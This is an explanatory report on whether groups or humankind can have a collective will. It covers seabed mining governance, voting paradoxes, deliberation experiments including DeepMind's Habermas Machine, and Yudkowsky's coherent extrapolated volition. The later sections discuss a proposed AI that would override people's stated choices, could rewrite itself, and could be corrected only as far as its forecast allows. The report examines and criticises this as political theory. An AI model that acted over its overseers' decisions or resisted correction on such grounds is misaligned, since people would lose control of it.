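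The legal basis is a 1980 American statute that Congress passed as a stopgap while countries were still negotiating the Convention. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) describes how the government revived it. In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) issued a rule that lets a company apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together. The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied the next day for 65,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, about twice the area of Belgium. NOAA found in May that the application met the statute's requirements, and the company expects the process to finish by early 2027.

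Two other subsidiaries of The Metals Company, Nauru Ocean Resources and Tonga Offshore Mining, hold exploration contracts with the Authority that cover parts of this area. One corporate group is therefore dealing with both the United States and the Authority, each of which claims the power to license the same stretch of seabed. The Authority opened an inquiry into whether the two subsidiaries were breaking their contracts, and the subsidiaries challenged its handling of the matter before the Seabed Disputes Chamber. The Chamber issued provisional orders in both cases on 18 July 2026, according to documents listed by the International Seabed Authority (2026).

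That same month the Council considered an application from Nauru Ocean Resources to extend its contract. Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reports that the extension was granted. An organisation can consistently investigate a company and also extend its contract, because following its own rules means not treating a suspected breach as proven. A body that could cancel contracts whenever its members were angry would be a less reliable agent.

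The member states disagreed about mining, but all of them reaffirmed that the Authority alone may regulate it in the Area. By the end of the July session, 46 countries supported a moratorium or precautionary pause until scientists know more about the deep sea, while others complained about the delay in finishing the rules. Blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026) reports that the member states again postponed a review of whether the Authority is working effectively for the benefit of humanity. They also gave mining contractors provisional observer status, which the environmental organisation WWF said sent the wrong signal. In November, MiningMX's *Deep-sea mining sparks fierce global debate ahead of COP31* (2026) reported that some countries were pressing for a ban before the year's climate summit.

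### A will of mankind or an agreement among states

The best argument that the Authority expresses a will of mankind is that most of the world's people live in its member states, including some whose governments agree on little else. These governments also revise their positions through discussion. In March 2025, delegates agreed that the regulations should prevent "harmful effects" on the marine environment, where the draft had referred to "serious harm". If a collective will can be the outcome of a process, mankind may form one this way.

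But the process takes place among delegates who follow their governments' instructions, and it produces positions that governments can accept. A government may accept a clause on the seabed in return for help with something else. Nobody has asked the world's people whether they want the nodules mined, so the Authority cannot summarize their wishes either. The 46 countries that want a pause and the countries that want to start mining both say they are acting for mankind. The Authority's members negotiate over the text because they have no access to a will of mankind that could settle the disagreement.

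More accurately, states have agreed to hold the deep seabed for mankind and to stop one another from taking it. The International Seabed Authority is a group agent whose members are states, and mankind is its beneficiary. This description avoids the mistake of treating a species as an agent. It also fits the Authority's voting rules, which are poorly suited to finding out what eight billion people want.

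The agreement may still bind a country that never joined. Treaties generally bind only the states that accept them, but customary international law, which grows out of what states generally do and accept as law, can bind the rest. In July 2026 the Assembly's agenda included a proposal to ask the Seabed Disputes Chamber for an opinion on what mining by non-members would mean for the Authority. The United States voted for the General Assembly's 1970 declaration, which called the seabed the common heritage of mankind. Its 1980 mining statute records that it did so on the understanding that a later treaty would define the phrase. A court could decide from such evidence whether the United States is free to license mining in the Area. It would be deciding what states had consented to, and would not have to find out what mankind wants.

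## What changes when people talk to one another

According to some defenders of a collective will, whatever people come to want by dealing with one another is what they want together. Governments bargained over the deep seabed through delegates, but researchers have also studied ordinary people by asking them what they want, letting them discuss it or see what others chose, and then asking again.

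### Majorities that go round in circles

Ann, Ben and Carla, the three friends who could not settle on an afternoon out, rank their options like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Film | Walk | Museum |
| Ben | Walk | Museum | Film |
| Carla | Museum | Film | Walk |

Their majority preferences form a cycle, so every option loses to one of the others. If they vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the result depends on which two they vote on first. Starting with the film and the walk leads to the museum, and starting with the walk and the museum leads to the film, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the outing.

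Three people can rank three options in 216 ways, leaving out ties, and 12 of these produce a cycle. If people ranked the options at random, a cycle would occur about one time in 18, and more often with more people or more options.

In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that switching to another voting rule does not get rid of the difficulty. He considered rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, and asked for four things:

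- The rule works whatever rankings people submit.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how each person ranks those two (independence).
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always become the group's.

No rule satisfies all four conditions and always produces a consistent ranking, in which a group that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Voting on pairs satisfies all four but can produce a cycle. Other rules avoid cycles but violate one of the conditions, usually independence.

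Suppose five friends choose a holiday by giving two points to their first choice and one to their second. Three of them rank the beach first, then the city, then the mountains. The other two rank the city first, then the mountains, then the beach. The city wins by seven points to the beach's six. Then the two who prefer the city hear that it will rain in the mountains, and they rank the mountains last. The beach now gets eight points and wins, although nobody has changed their mind about whether the beach is better than the city. The two could make the city win again by pretending they still preferred the mountains to the beach.

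Riker, the critic of Rousseau's general will, argued in 1982 that such results make the idea of a popular will meaningless. If an outcome depends on the rule and the agenda as well as on the voters, we cannot tell from it what the voters wanted. Gerry Mackie, an American political scientist, replies that damaging cycles are rare in practice. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), List, Luskin and colleagues think this may well be right, but ask what keeps cycles rare.

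Mackie's answer deals with only part of Riker's worry, because even without a cycle, a voting rule can fail to pick the option that would beat every other head to head. The nine colleagues choosing lunch at the start of this report had no cycle in their preferences, yet pizza won on first choices and soup won head to head.

### How a conversation can remove a cycle

Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla start talking about how tired they are. They agree that the film takes the least effort, the museum takes more and the walk takes the most. Ben's and Carla's rankings already fit this order, because each of them likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Ann's doesn't, because she wants the film but would take the walk over the museum. If she decides she is tired and puts the museum second, the cycle disappears. The museum now beats both the film and the walk by two to one, although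 everybody still has the same first choice.

Preferences of this kind are called single-peaked. The options can be arranged in a line, and each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. The Scottish economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when an odd number of people have such preferences, the favourite of the person in the middle beats every other option. The friends can disagree on what to do as long as they agree on what the choice is about, which List and colleagues call meta-agreement.

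But the friends might have talked about money instead. The walk is free, the film costs £8 and the museum costs £15. Ann and Carla's original rankings fit this order, and only Ben's doesn't. If he decides he cares about cost and puts the film second, the film beats both of its rivals. So the friends would choose the museum after talking about effort, but the film after talking about money. Either conversation gives them a consistent majority preference, and their original wishes don't determine which conversation they will have.

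Getting people to place the options along one line may be nearly as hard as getting them to agree. One person may judge a new power station by its cost, for example, and another by its effect on jobs in the town.

### Thirteen questions before and after discussion

List and colleagues looked for this effect in nine Deliberative Polls, a format that the American political scientist James Fishkin devised. The organisers interview a random sample of the public and invite them to spend a weekend together. Participants read balanced briefing papers, talk in randomly assigned small groups with a neutral moderator, and question competing experts. At the end they answer the original questions again. The nine polls had 2,000 participants and covered thirteen issues, each with three to five options to rank.

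The researchers measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line. For the three friends, this share rises from two-thirds to 100 per cent after they talk.

| Issues | Cases | Average share before | Average share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little discussed beforehand: electricity policies in Texas, tax sharing around New Haven | 7 | 49% | 63% |
| Somewhat discussed: the goals of electricity policy in Texas | 3 | 31% | 42% |
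| Much discussed: New Haven's airport, Australia's head of state, the British monarchy | 3 | 75% | 74% |

Across all thirteen cases, the share rose by about 10 percentage points. It rose most, from 52 to 80 per cent, when residents of greater New Haven considered whether their towns should share property taxes, a question whose options run naturally from full local control to compulsory sharing. It rose more among participants who knew more at the end (15 points) than among those who knew less (5 points), so participants were probably not just copying politicians they liked. Most of the polls had only before-and-after interviews, but in New Haven half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed taxes first. The change on taxes came largely or entirely while each half was discussing taxes, which is good evidence that the discussion caused it.

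Riker accepted that discussion might give voters a common view of what was at stake, but only on minor issues. List and colleagues found that discussion did this only on issues that had received little or moderate attention. They reply that an issue, such as electricity policy, can be important without getting much attention.

By the researchers' measure, agreement on first choices fell in nine of the thirteen cases. However, participants came to agree more about what they were disagreeing about.

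Two other results matter more for the idea of a collective will. In all thirteen cases, some option was already unbeaten in head-to-head votes before anyone met, so there was no cycle over the top choice for discussion to resolve. In eight of the thirteen, discussion changed which option was unbeaten. In one Texas poll, 69 per cent of those with a first choice initially favoured building wind or solar plants and 17 per cent favoured saving energy. After the weekend's discussion, the figures were 29 and 51 per cent.

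Something similar happened in Australia in 1999, shortly before a referendum on replacing the Queen with a president appointed by parliament. Over the weekend, the share of participants who made that proposal their first choice rose from 21 to 64 per cent, mostly because people stopped favouring a directly elected president. The participants had learned a good deal, which is a reason to take their later view seriously, but the electorate as a whole, which had no such weekend, rejected the proposal by about 55 per cent to 45.

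### When everyone in the room already agrees

The organisers of Deliberative Polls mix people with different opinions. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports an experiment that instead grouped people from the same city. In the summer of 2005, 63 people from Boulder, Colorado, which is mainly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mainly conservative, met in small groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives became more conservative. Opinions became more alike within the groups, while the gap between the two cities grew.

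When like-minded people discuss an issue, they tend to come away with more extreme views, which researchers call group polarisation. One common explanation is that they know different arguments for the same side. Suppose each of six people knows two arguments for a climate treaty that the others haven't heard, and all six know the same argument against it. After an hour of discussion, each has heard twelve arguments for the treaty and still only one against. All six may be reasoning sensibly about what they have heard. Sunstein (2009) adds that a group that keeps to itself can learn to discredit what outsiders believe, so outside views don't stop its members from becoming more extreme.

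The study was small and had no mixed groups for comparison, so it doesn't show what the people from Boulder would have thought after an evening with people from Colorado Springs. Fishkin (2025), in *Trust in the Demos Isn’t Naive — It’s Empirical*, argues that structured discussion can reduce polarisation. His format differs from the Colorado one in ways that ought to matter, such as its use of mixed groups and experts. But if the format determines whether people's views converge or diverge, whoever chooses it has a large influence on what the public ends up wanting.

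Discussion also changes the views of jurors, who don't choose their company. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, ran more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 people who were eligible for jury service. When jurors had to agree on a sum of money, the sum was systematically higher than the median of the figures they had favoured privately. The researchers argue that this happens because arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one.

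An observer could correct for a regular bias like this by adding something to the median. But *Deliberating about Dollars* also reports that individual jurors' awards were already erratic, and that deliberation made awards more erratic still. When jurors deliberated, an injured person's compensation depended more on which jury heard the case than it would have if the jurors had simply voted.

### The same songs in eight worlds

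A music experiment at Columbia University came close to running the same history twice, which none of these studies could do. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website that offered 48 songs by unknown bands. Its 14,341 visitors, most of them young Americans, could listen to the songs, rate them and download any they liked.

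The researchers randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to a version of the site that showed only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the rest among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where visitors could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. The worlds started with the same songs and no downloads, and random assignment meant that their visitors differed only by chance. The team ran the experiment twice, with different people. In the first run, each visitor saw the songs in a random order, and in the second, the most downloaded songs were at the top.

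In both runs, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular in all eight worlds than among visitors who chose without seeing the counts. Different songs also did well in different worlds. To check that this wasn't just luck, the researchers repeatedly split the independent visitors into two halves and compared each song's share of downloads in each half. A song's share differed more between worlds than between these halves. Inequality and unpredictability were both greater in the second run, where the site made popularity more obvious.

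Quality still had some effect. If we take a song's popularity among the independent visitors as a measure of its quality, the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and colleagues conclude that this unpredictability is inherent in the process, and that learning more about the songs or the listeners would not remove it.

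That is a serious difficulty for predicting a collective will from complete knowledge of individuals. However, people have only weak preferences among songs by 48 unknown bands, and more than half the visitors downloaded nothing. They have firmer views about prisons or immigration, which social influence may change less. On the other hand, the visitors could not share opinions or see advertising, and the researchers expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets.

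*Leading the Herd astray* reports a later experiment with 12,207 participants, in which the researchers inverted the popularity figures so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. The false popularity became real over time for most songs, but not for the market as a whole. If a collective will is whatever people settle on together, then the participants came to "want" many of those songs because the researchers had misled them about what other people wanted.

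### A machine that looks for common ground

The visitors to the music site learned only what others had chosen. They didn't learn why. The best-known recent attempt to help groups exchange reasons is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He had proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in Britain, usually in groups of five, with questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. It works like this:

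1. Each member spends five minutes privately writing a paragraph with an opinion and, usually, reasons for it.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these paragraphs.
3. A second model predicts, from each member's paragraph, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes, and passes on the drafts that do best.
5. The members rank these statements themselves, and the winner comes back to them for criticism, again in private.
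6. The system writes new statements in the light of the criticisms, and the members rank those too.
7. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

A full round takes about 15 minutes. The fourth step counts the votes with the Schulze method, which keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. The method always produces a ranking, so by Arrow's theorem it must violate one of his conditions, in this case independence.

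To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators received training and earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers allowed for length. The machine's lead was modest, and the experiment did not compare it with professional mediators.

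The effect on people's own opinions bears more directly on the question of a collective will. The researchers measured agreement in each group as the percentage on the larger side minus the percentage on the smaller, so a group that splits four to one scores 60 and one that splits three to two scores 20. After the discussions, the average score was about 8 points higher. One person moving from the smaller side to the larger in one group out of five would produce the same rise. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

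Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a group statement, and their agreement did not change. Tessler and colleagues take this to show that mediation had more effect than exposure to other views. The comparison supports that, but it didn't test ordinary conversation, because these participants couldn't answer one another or ask questions. The researchers also found signs of similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so drafting and revising a common text may matter more than whether a person or an AI writes it.

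The group statements reflected minority views as well as the majority's. The researchers estimate that minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average and had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statement and 36 per cent in the revised one. Even so, people's opinions moved towards the majority more often than away from it. People can also agree with a statement without changing their minds. Participants reported no change in their view in 60 per cent of rounds, and the researchers accept that people may endorse a statement because they think the process was fair.

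The best evidence that discussion leads people to the same view comes from the last part of the study. In April and May 2023, 200 people chosen to match the British population met in separate groups to discuss the same nine questions over three weeks. On five of the nine, opinion tended to shift in the same direction across the groups. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Opinions on Brexit did not change.

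This differs from the music experiment, where groups drawn from one population went different ways. But the researchers call the analysis exploratory, and one system wrote the statements for every group. If its statements slightly favoured one side, they could have pushed all the groups the same way. The researchers found no clear sign that groups given more slanted statements moved further, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

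### Criticism and later work

Habermas himself objected to the machine, arguing that the researchers had misunderstood his theory, according to a German newspaper report summarised in *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025). Volpe develops a similar objection in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025). According to the summary in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never held that people should steer a discussion towards consensus. A system that searches for the most acceptable wording does steer towards it. The worry is reasonable, since two people can endorse a sentence because it is vague enough to suit them both.

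Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, complains that the design gives people a secondary role, in which they supply paragraphs and rankings but never speak to each other. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, acknowledge that although people may be franker when they write in private, they have little chance to build trust, which they may need to carry out an agreement. The machine therefore tests only part of the claim that a collective will lies in interaction, because participants influence one another only through text that the machine wrote.

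Another doubt concerns why people liked the statements. Cohen and Kugelberg (2025), in *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, suggest that participants may have trusted the system because it seemed objective, without realising how much depended on its designers' choices, such as the method of ranking. Not everyone feels that trust. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) discusses research in which some groups of people were much less willing to take part in a deliberation if AI would help to run it. People who refuse to join leave no trace in the group's statement. (The same paper calls all 5,734 of DeepMind's participants representative of Britain, but the researchers recruited most of them through an online platform.)

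The published experiments also cover only very small groups. For a thousand residents, Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest a hundred tables of ten. The machine would find a statement for each table, then combine the tables in clusters of ten, and finally combine the clusters. They stress that nobody has yet shown that this works. The result could depend on who sits where. Suppose nine people sit at three tables of three, four of them support a plan, and each table reports its majority view. If two supporters sit at one table and two at another, the plan wins at two tables. If one supporter then moves to the third table, the plan wins at only one. A system that looks for a compromise at each table should have less of this problem than one that counts majorities, but it could still leave out a view that only a small minority holds at every table.

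*Habermolt* (2026) identifies a different limit, that participants still have to read, write and come back, and explores letting AI representatives deliberate for them. This would save a great deal of time, but it would also remove what makes interaction interesting, which is its effect on the participants. If a woman's representative changes its position after a good argument, she has not heard the argument herself, and she may find that she is recorded as agreeing with something she still opposes.

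### Whether interaction leads to one outcome

The mock juries and the Texas polls show that someone who knew what every juror, listener or voter would want if left alone would often be wrong about what the same people want after they have talked. Defenders of supra-individual dynamics are therefore right that interaction produces facts that a summary of isolated individuals does not contain. If a collective will were only such a summary, knowing what each person would want alone would be enough to work it out.

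To say that interaction produces one result is to make a further claim. The eight musical worlds are direct evidence against it, at least where preferences are weak, and the three friends show that it can be false even when everyone is consistent and open to reason. A defender of the claim could specify the right kind of conversation, including who takes part, what they read and which question comes first. Some choices are easy to justify, such as accurate briefing papers. But accuracy doesn't settle whether Ann, Ben and Carla should talk about effort or money, and a designer who decides this for them has the same power as someone who sets the agenda for a vote.

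A defender could instead claim less, and say that a group wants only what it would come to want in nearly all of the conversations it might reasonably have. By this test, the visitors to the music site had no favourite song, although they did reject the worst ones. British opinion on prisons might pass if other mediators and formats gave the same result. A group would then have no collective will on many questions. Yudkowsky's proposal is similar in that it calls for action only where people's extrapolated wishes agree.

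Even then, a result can recur for a bad reason. A mock juror who later learned that large sums are simply easier to argue for might well want to go back to the lower figure.

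## The proposal to extrapolate humankind's volition

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal would have a very powerful AI correct the decisions of everyone alive by standards they already hold, as a juror does when he goes back to the lower figure. The AI would forecast what people would choose if they understood more and had thought about it together, and it would act only where those choices agreed. He called this humankind's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV.

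Yudkowsky thought the hardest part of building such an AI would be designing a framework for its goals that didn't automatically wipe out humanity. The second hardest would be choosing something good for it to do. He didn't trust programmers, including himself, to write down the right moral principles on the first attempt, so he proposed CEV as a way to refer the question to humanity.

### Fred and the two boxes

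The essay begins with one person, Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Anyone who hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is to have box B.

A friend who knows where the diamond is can act on Fred's volition without any theory, because knowing this one extra fact would barely change Fred. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what code Fred would want a powerful AI to have. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and he might become any of several different people, who would write different code. Even so, some of his present wishes already apply. For example, he wouldn't want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he may not know what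 a solar system is.

### How the forecast would change people

Yudkowsky describes the changes in four phrases. If people "knew more", they would avoid mistakes like Fred's about the boxes. If they "thought faster", they would also avoid errors of reasoning. For example, someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might prefer a simpler method after another week of thought.

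The third phrase is "were more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people. An AI that could examine Fred's mind finds that he hates Steve and has made up the reason. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that this belief will grow stronger as he gets older. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the killing. The forecast overrides Fred's desire to kill Steve because of the kind of person Fred wishes to be. If Fred had instead wished to be more ruthless, the same step would have included the killing in his volition.

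The phrase "had grown up farther together" adds people's influence on one another to the forecast. Yudkowsky includes this influence both because it happens and because some of it makes people kinder. The second reason favours the influences that make people kinder, even if others are more likely. The forecast would also count a desire of Fred's only if Fred wants it to count.

### Spread, muddle and distance

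Even a very capable AI might be unable to forecast some wishes. Yudkowsky suggested three rough measures of this difficulty and expected to replace them with something better.

Spread is unpredictability. Fred's volition about bananas is spread out if he has a 30 per cent chance of wanting one tomorrow and nobody can find out whether he will. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the forecast to the present Fred. At a short distance he would readily agree with it, at a medium distance he would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious, and at a long distance he would find it incomprehensible.

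Whether a volition is really Fred's depends most on its distance from him. He would recognise his own wish in box B. If he could not understand the forecast, it would be his only because a long chain of steps connected it to him. Yudkowsky thinks people helping a friend should go no further than the friend would readily agree to, because people predict one another badly and like to interfere. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky relaxes this rule for a very powerful AI, because a machine that warned Fred and then obeyed him could do enormous harm.

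When there is too much spread and muddle, the AI is supposed to leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess.

### How ten people can outweigh sixty

Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement among many people's extrapolated volitions without strong opposition. It depends on how strongly and clearly people hold their wishes, as well as how many people hold them. He says a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60 per cent.

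He gives no formula, so the weights in this table are invented. Each side's total is the number of people multiplied by the strength and the clarity of their preference.

| | People | Strength (0 to 10) | Clarity (0 to 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | 60 | 2 | 0.5 | 60 |
| Against | 10 | 8 | 1 | 80 |
| Indifferent | 30 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The proposal would win a vote by 60 to 10, but the opposition is stronger on these weights. If the sixty thought the matter through and were no longer muddled, their total would rise to 120. The AI might still not act, because ten people would still object strongly, and Yudkowsky wants it to be easier to counter coherence than to create it.

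Some readers have taken the name to mean that people's volitions are bound to agree. Yudkowsky clarified, in a passage quoted on the online forum LessWrong, that the AI should act only on the parts that are coherent. Where people might settle on several different things, the AI should keep the possibilities open rather than choose among them.

### Stopping and steering

The essay requires less agreement for an AI to prevent something than to bring something about, because people lose much less if the AI wrongly prevents something. If there are a thousand possible futures, an AI that rules out one of them leaves people 999, while an AI that steers them into one takes away the other 999.

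As distance and spread increase, the case for steering people toward an outcome weakens faster than the case for preventing one. Yudkowsky imagines an 80 per cent chance that our far-future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying all the cheesecakes.

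These rules would protect minorities, but two days after drafting them Yudkowsky demoted them to auxiliary rules. He had come to see CEV as an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure whose main purpose is to find out which procedure people would prefer instead. The rules about influence might suit a world people had chosen to live in, but they need not be part of the starting procedure. If replacing that procedure always required a compromise, he reasoned, people might never get rid of the programmers' first attempt. He therefore wanted any side that won strongly enough to be able to rewrite it completely.

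Companies and states, by contrast, usually require more agreement to change their rules than to make ordinary decisions. A British company needs three-quarters of the votes cast to change its articles, but only a simple majority for ordinary business, because whoever controls the rules can later control everything else. Yudkowsky had a reason to fear being stuck with a bad first draft, but his revision removes a minority's protection when the rules are open to change, which is when the minority has most to lose.

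### What humankind would decide

On 12 June 2004, a member of the SL4 mailing list described the collective volition as data that an AI would use to work out what people want. Yudkowsky rejected this description and wrote that the question is what extrapolated humankind would decide, and that what it would want is only a special case of that.

He had two reasons. First, an AI whose goal was to satisfy human desires could succeed by altering people so that their desires were easy to satisfy. An AI that had instead adopted people's way of deciding would do this only if people would choose it. Second, some choices are hard to express as desires of various strengths, such as whether to look for the best option or accept the first one that is good enough. So the AI should treat its own decisions, including whether to rewrite or replace itself, as approximations of humankind's.

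This change makes the claim about humankind more demanding, because eight billion people need a shared procedure to decide anything together, though not to each want something. Ann, Ben and Carla, whose preferences went round in a circle, would end up at the film or the museum depending on which pair of options they voted on first. Likewise, the question of what humankind would decide has no answer until somebody specifies how it decides.

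Yudkowsky makes a weaker proposal in the questions and answers at the end of the essay, where he says that the AI would extrapolate a "population volition" and not any individual's. It would estimate a range of possible outcomes for humankind as a statistical aggregate, then choose something acceptable across that range. The choice might not match the best decision of any individual or the best vote of any actual population. Such a choice is much easier to defend than a decision by humankind, and it is enough for what he calls "emergency first aid", a limited set of measures to keep civilisation safe while people work out the rest for themselves.

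### Whether the proposal needs a group agent

The sceptic said that a will needs something that holds an aim, acts on it and lasts long enough to carry it out. In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would do all of this. Humankind would supply the wishes and would not have to be an agent, just as it does not have to be one for the International Seabed Authority to hold minerals on its behalf. So the objection that "humanity" is only a classification does not defeat the proposal.

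It does not follow that the AI would be carrying out humankind's own decisions. The members of a company go along with its procedure, some unwillingly. Collins pointed out that no rule turns eight billion people's separate decisions into one, and under CEV the programmers would write such a rule without anyone else having accepted it. Yudkowsky answers that the extrapolated people could replace the rule, but they would have to do so by the method it laid down. Voters in Ireland also approved a way of counting votes through the very counts in question, but they cast real ballots, which the extrapolated people would not do.

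*Time to think about ASI constitutions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly objects that CEV assumes some mechanism that can reduce many people's opinions to a "we", and that Yudkowsky leaves its implementation vague. He says much more about what the mechanism should achieve than about how it would work.

However, he writes that a CEV has "no moral authority" and that nobody would have to change an opinion to match it. He also expects direct voting to take over once people's decisions come close enough to their volitions. The AI would act on a forecast of those volitions only until then, which is a more modest role than his message to SL4 implies.

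### One conversation or several

Modelling how people would influence one another could give more than one result. Suppose the AI models four equally likely ways humankind's discussions could go. These invented figures are the shares of people who end up supporting each of three measures.

| | Course 1 | Course 2 | Course 3 | Course 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent an engineered plague | 97% | 96% | 98% | 97% |
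| Abolish private property | 90% | 8% | 91% | 7% |
| Abolish compulsory schooling | 52% | 49% | 51% | 50% |

Nearly everyone wants to prevent the plague, however the discussion goes. People remain divided about abolishing compulsory schooling. On property, they nearly always reach agreement, but sometimes they agree to abolish it and sometimes to keep it. Average support for abolishing property is about the same as for abolishing compulsory schooling, so an AI that looked only at averages would miss this difference. The AI in Yudkowsky's proposal would keep both options open on property. If his defenders define a collective will as whatever emerges from interaction, humankind has at least two possible wills about property, and nothing makes either of them the real one.

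Yudkowsky also accepts that starting from different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard. "Okay. Whatever," he writes, so long as people end up in a good place to live. He adds that the outcome could depend on a bird singing outside the programmers' window. This is sensible if the goal is a good future, but it means giving up the idea that humanity has a single will to find.

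Leaving options open is a partial answer, because it stops the AI from presenting one possible result as the only one. But some options expire. If a town cannot agree whether to build houses on a meadow, leaving it alone preserves both options for a while, but the families who needed the houses may move away.

The AI also has to decide which conversations to model and how likely each one is. Suppose courses 1 and 3 begin with poverty, and courses 2 and 4 with personal freedom. A programmer who modelled mostly discussions that begin with poverty would find strong agreement on abolishing property. The result could also depend on whether people talked in small mixed groups or among compatriots. Keeping options open doesn't help, because the AI would see no disagreement that would give it a reason to hold back.

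Interaction also makes the forecast less reliable. Yudkowsky hopes that a population will be easier to predict than a person. The AI might be 99 per cent confident, for example, that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree with some statement. Pollsters rely on the same principle, since individual quirks tend to cancel out in a large sample, but this works only if the quirks are mostly independent. When people copy one another, a quirk can spread, as it did with the songs in the Columbia University experiment. A defence of CEV that relies on interaction therefore weakens one of the main reasons for thinking the forecast possible.

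### When humankind wants nothing

Yudkowsky accepts that the AI may find nothing that humankind can be said to want. If so, the AI should not answer an easier question and call the result humanity's wish.

He expects some agreement because many disputes depend on mistakes of fact or reasoning, or on impulses people would rather not have. He also thinks that people's goodwill can combine in a way that their hatred cannot. Gandhi and Martin Luther King wished everyone well, so their wishes could reinforce each other, whereas the wishes of two hostile communities conflict because each wants the other to suffer. This argument works better for general goodwill than for particular policies, since two people who wish everyone well can still disagree about whether to abolish private property.

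If the first attempt finds no agreement, Yudkowsky would let the AI try a few other reasonable definitions of wanting, for example by looking further ahead or considering things in a different order. He insists on a small search. Each extra definition adds another chance of finding agreement by accident. If that chance were 10 per cent for each definition, two independent attempts would have a 19 per cent chance of at least one false success, and twenty would have an 88 per cent chance. Trying ten distances into the future, with two orders for each, would already make twenty attempts, although they would not be fully independent.

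### Why not give each person their own wish

An AI could instead serve each person's volition separately and let anyone who wanted to join a collective do so. Yudkowsky's main objection is that this would be hard to undo. A collective procedure can hand power to individuals. But if the programmers begin by giving each person a separate sphere, no one has the authority to change the rules for how the spheres interact, so any mistake in those rules becomes permanent.

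He also considers babies. A six-month-old has no wish to become a typical adult. If an AI extrapolated only the baby's mind, it might help the baby grow into something its parents would not recognise as human. Parents and others care about how the child develops, but a purely individual procedure would ignore these people unless the baby's volition somehow referred to them.

The argument about reversibility works only if the collective leaves its starting arrangement open to change. Yudkowsky considers a world in which 80 per cent of people remain selfish even after extrapolation. They might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent from the procedure, who could not vote themselves back in. He calls this "a real possibility". A collective start can therefore be as irreversible as an individual one. A rule that nobody can lose their place in the procedure without consent would be safer, but he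 refuses to include such guarantees.

He expects humankind to adopt a bill of rights afterwards, but thinks that if he wrote down ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong. He also asks what he would advise al-Qaeda programmers who were building such an AI and sincerely feared making a mistake. He would not want them to write their certainties into it, and concludes that he should not write in his own either. His main safeguard is a possible "Last Judge", who would look at the forecast outcome and either approve it or stop the AI, but could not steer it.

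### Continuing to ask people

Hibbard objected in 2005 that history has no final state, so an AI should not work out a "final" collective volition in advance and adopt it as its values. He preferred continuing interaction between the AI and humanity. His AI would recognise people's happiness and unhappiness, combine them using a formula that gave extra weight to unhappiness and to the future, and learn what made people happy in the long run.

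The criticism is partly mistaken, since Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting procedure that people could replace, and expected voting to take its place. But he also wrote of a time when programmers would set the AI "irrevocably in motion". From then on, people could correct it only if the extrapolated volition allowed them to, and Hibbard was right to be uneasy about that.

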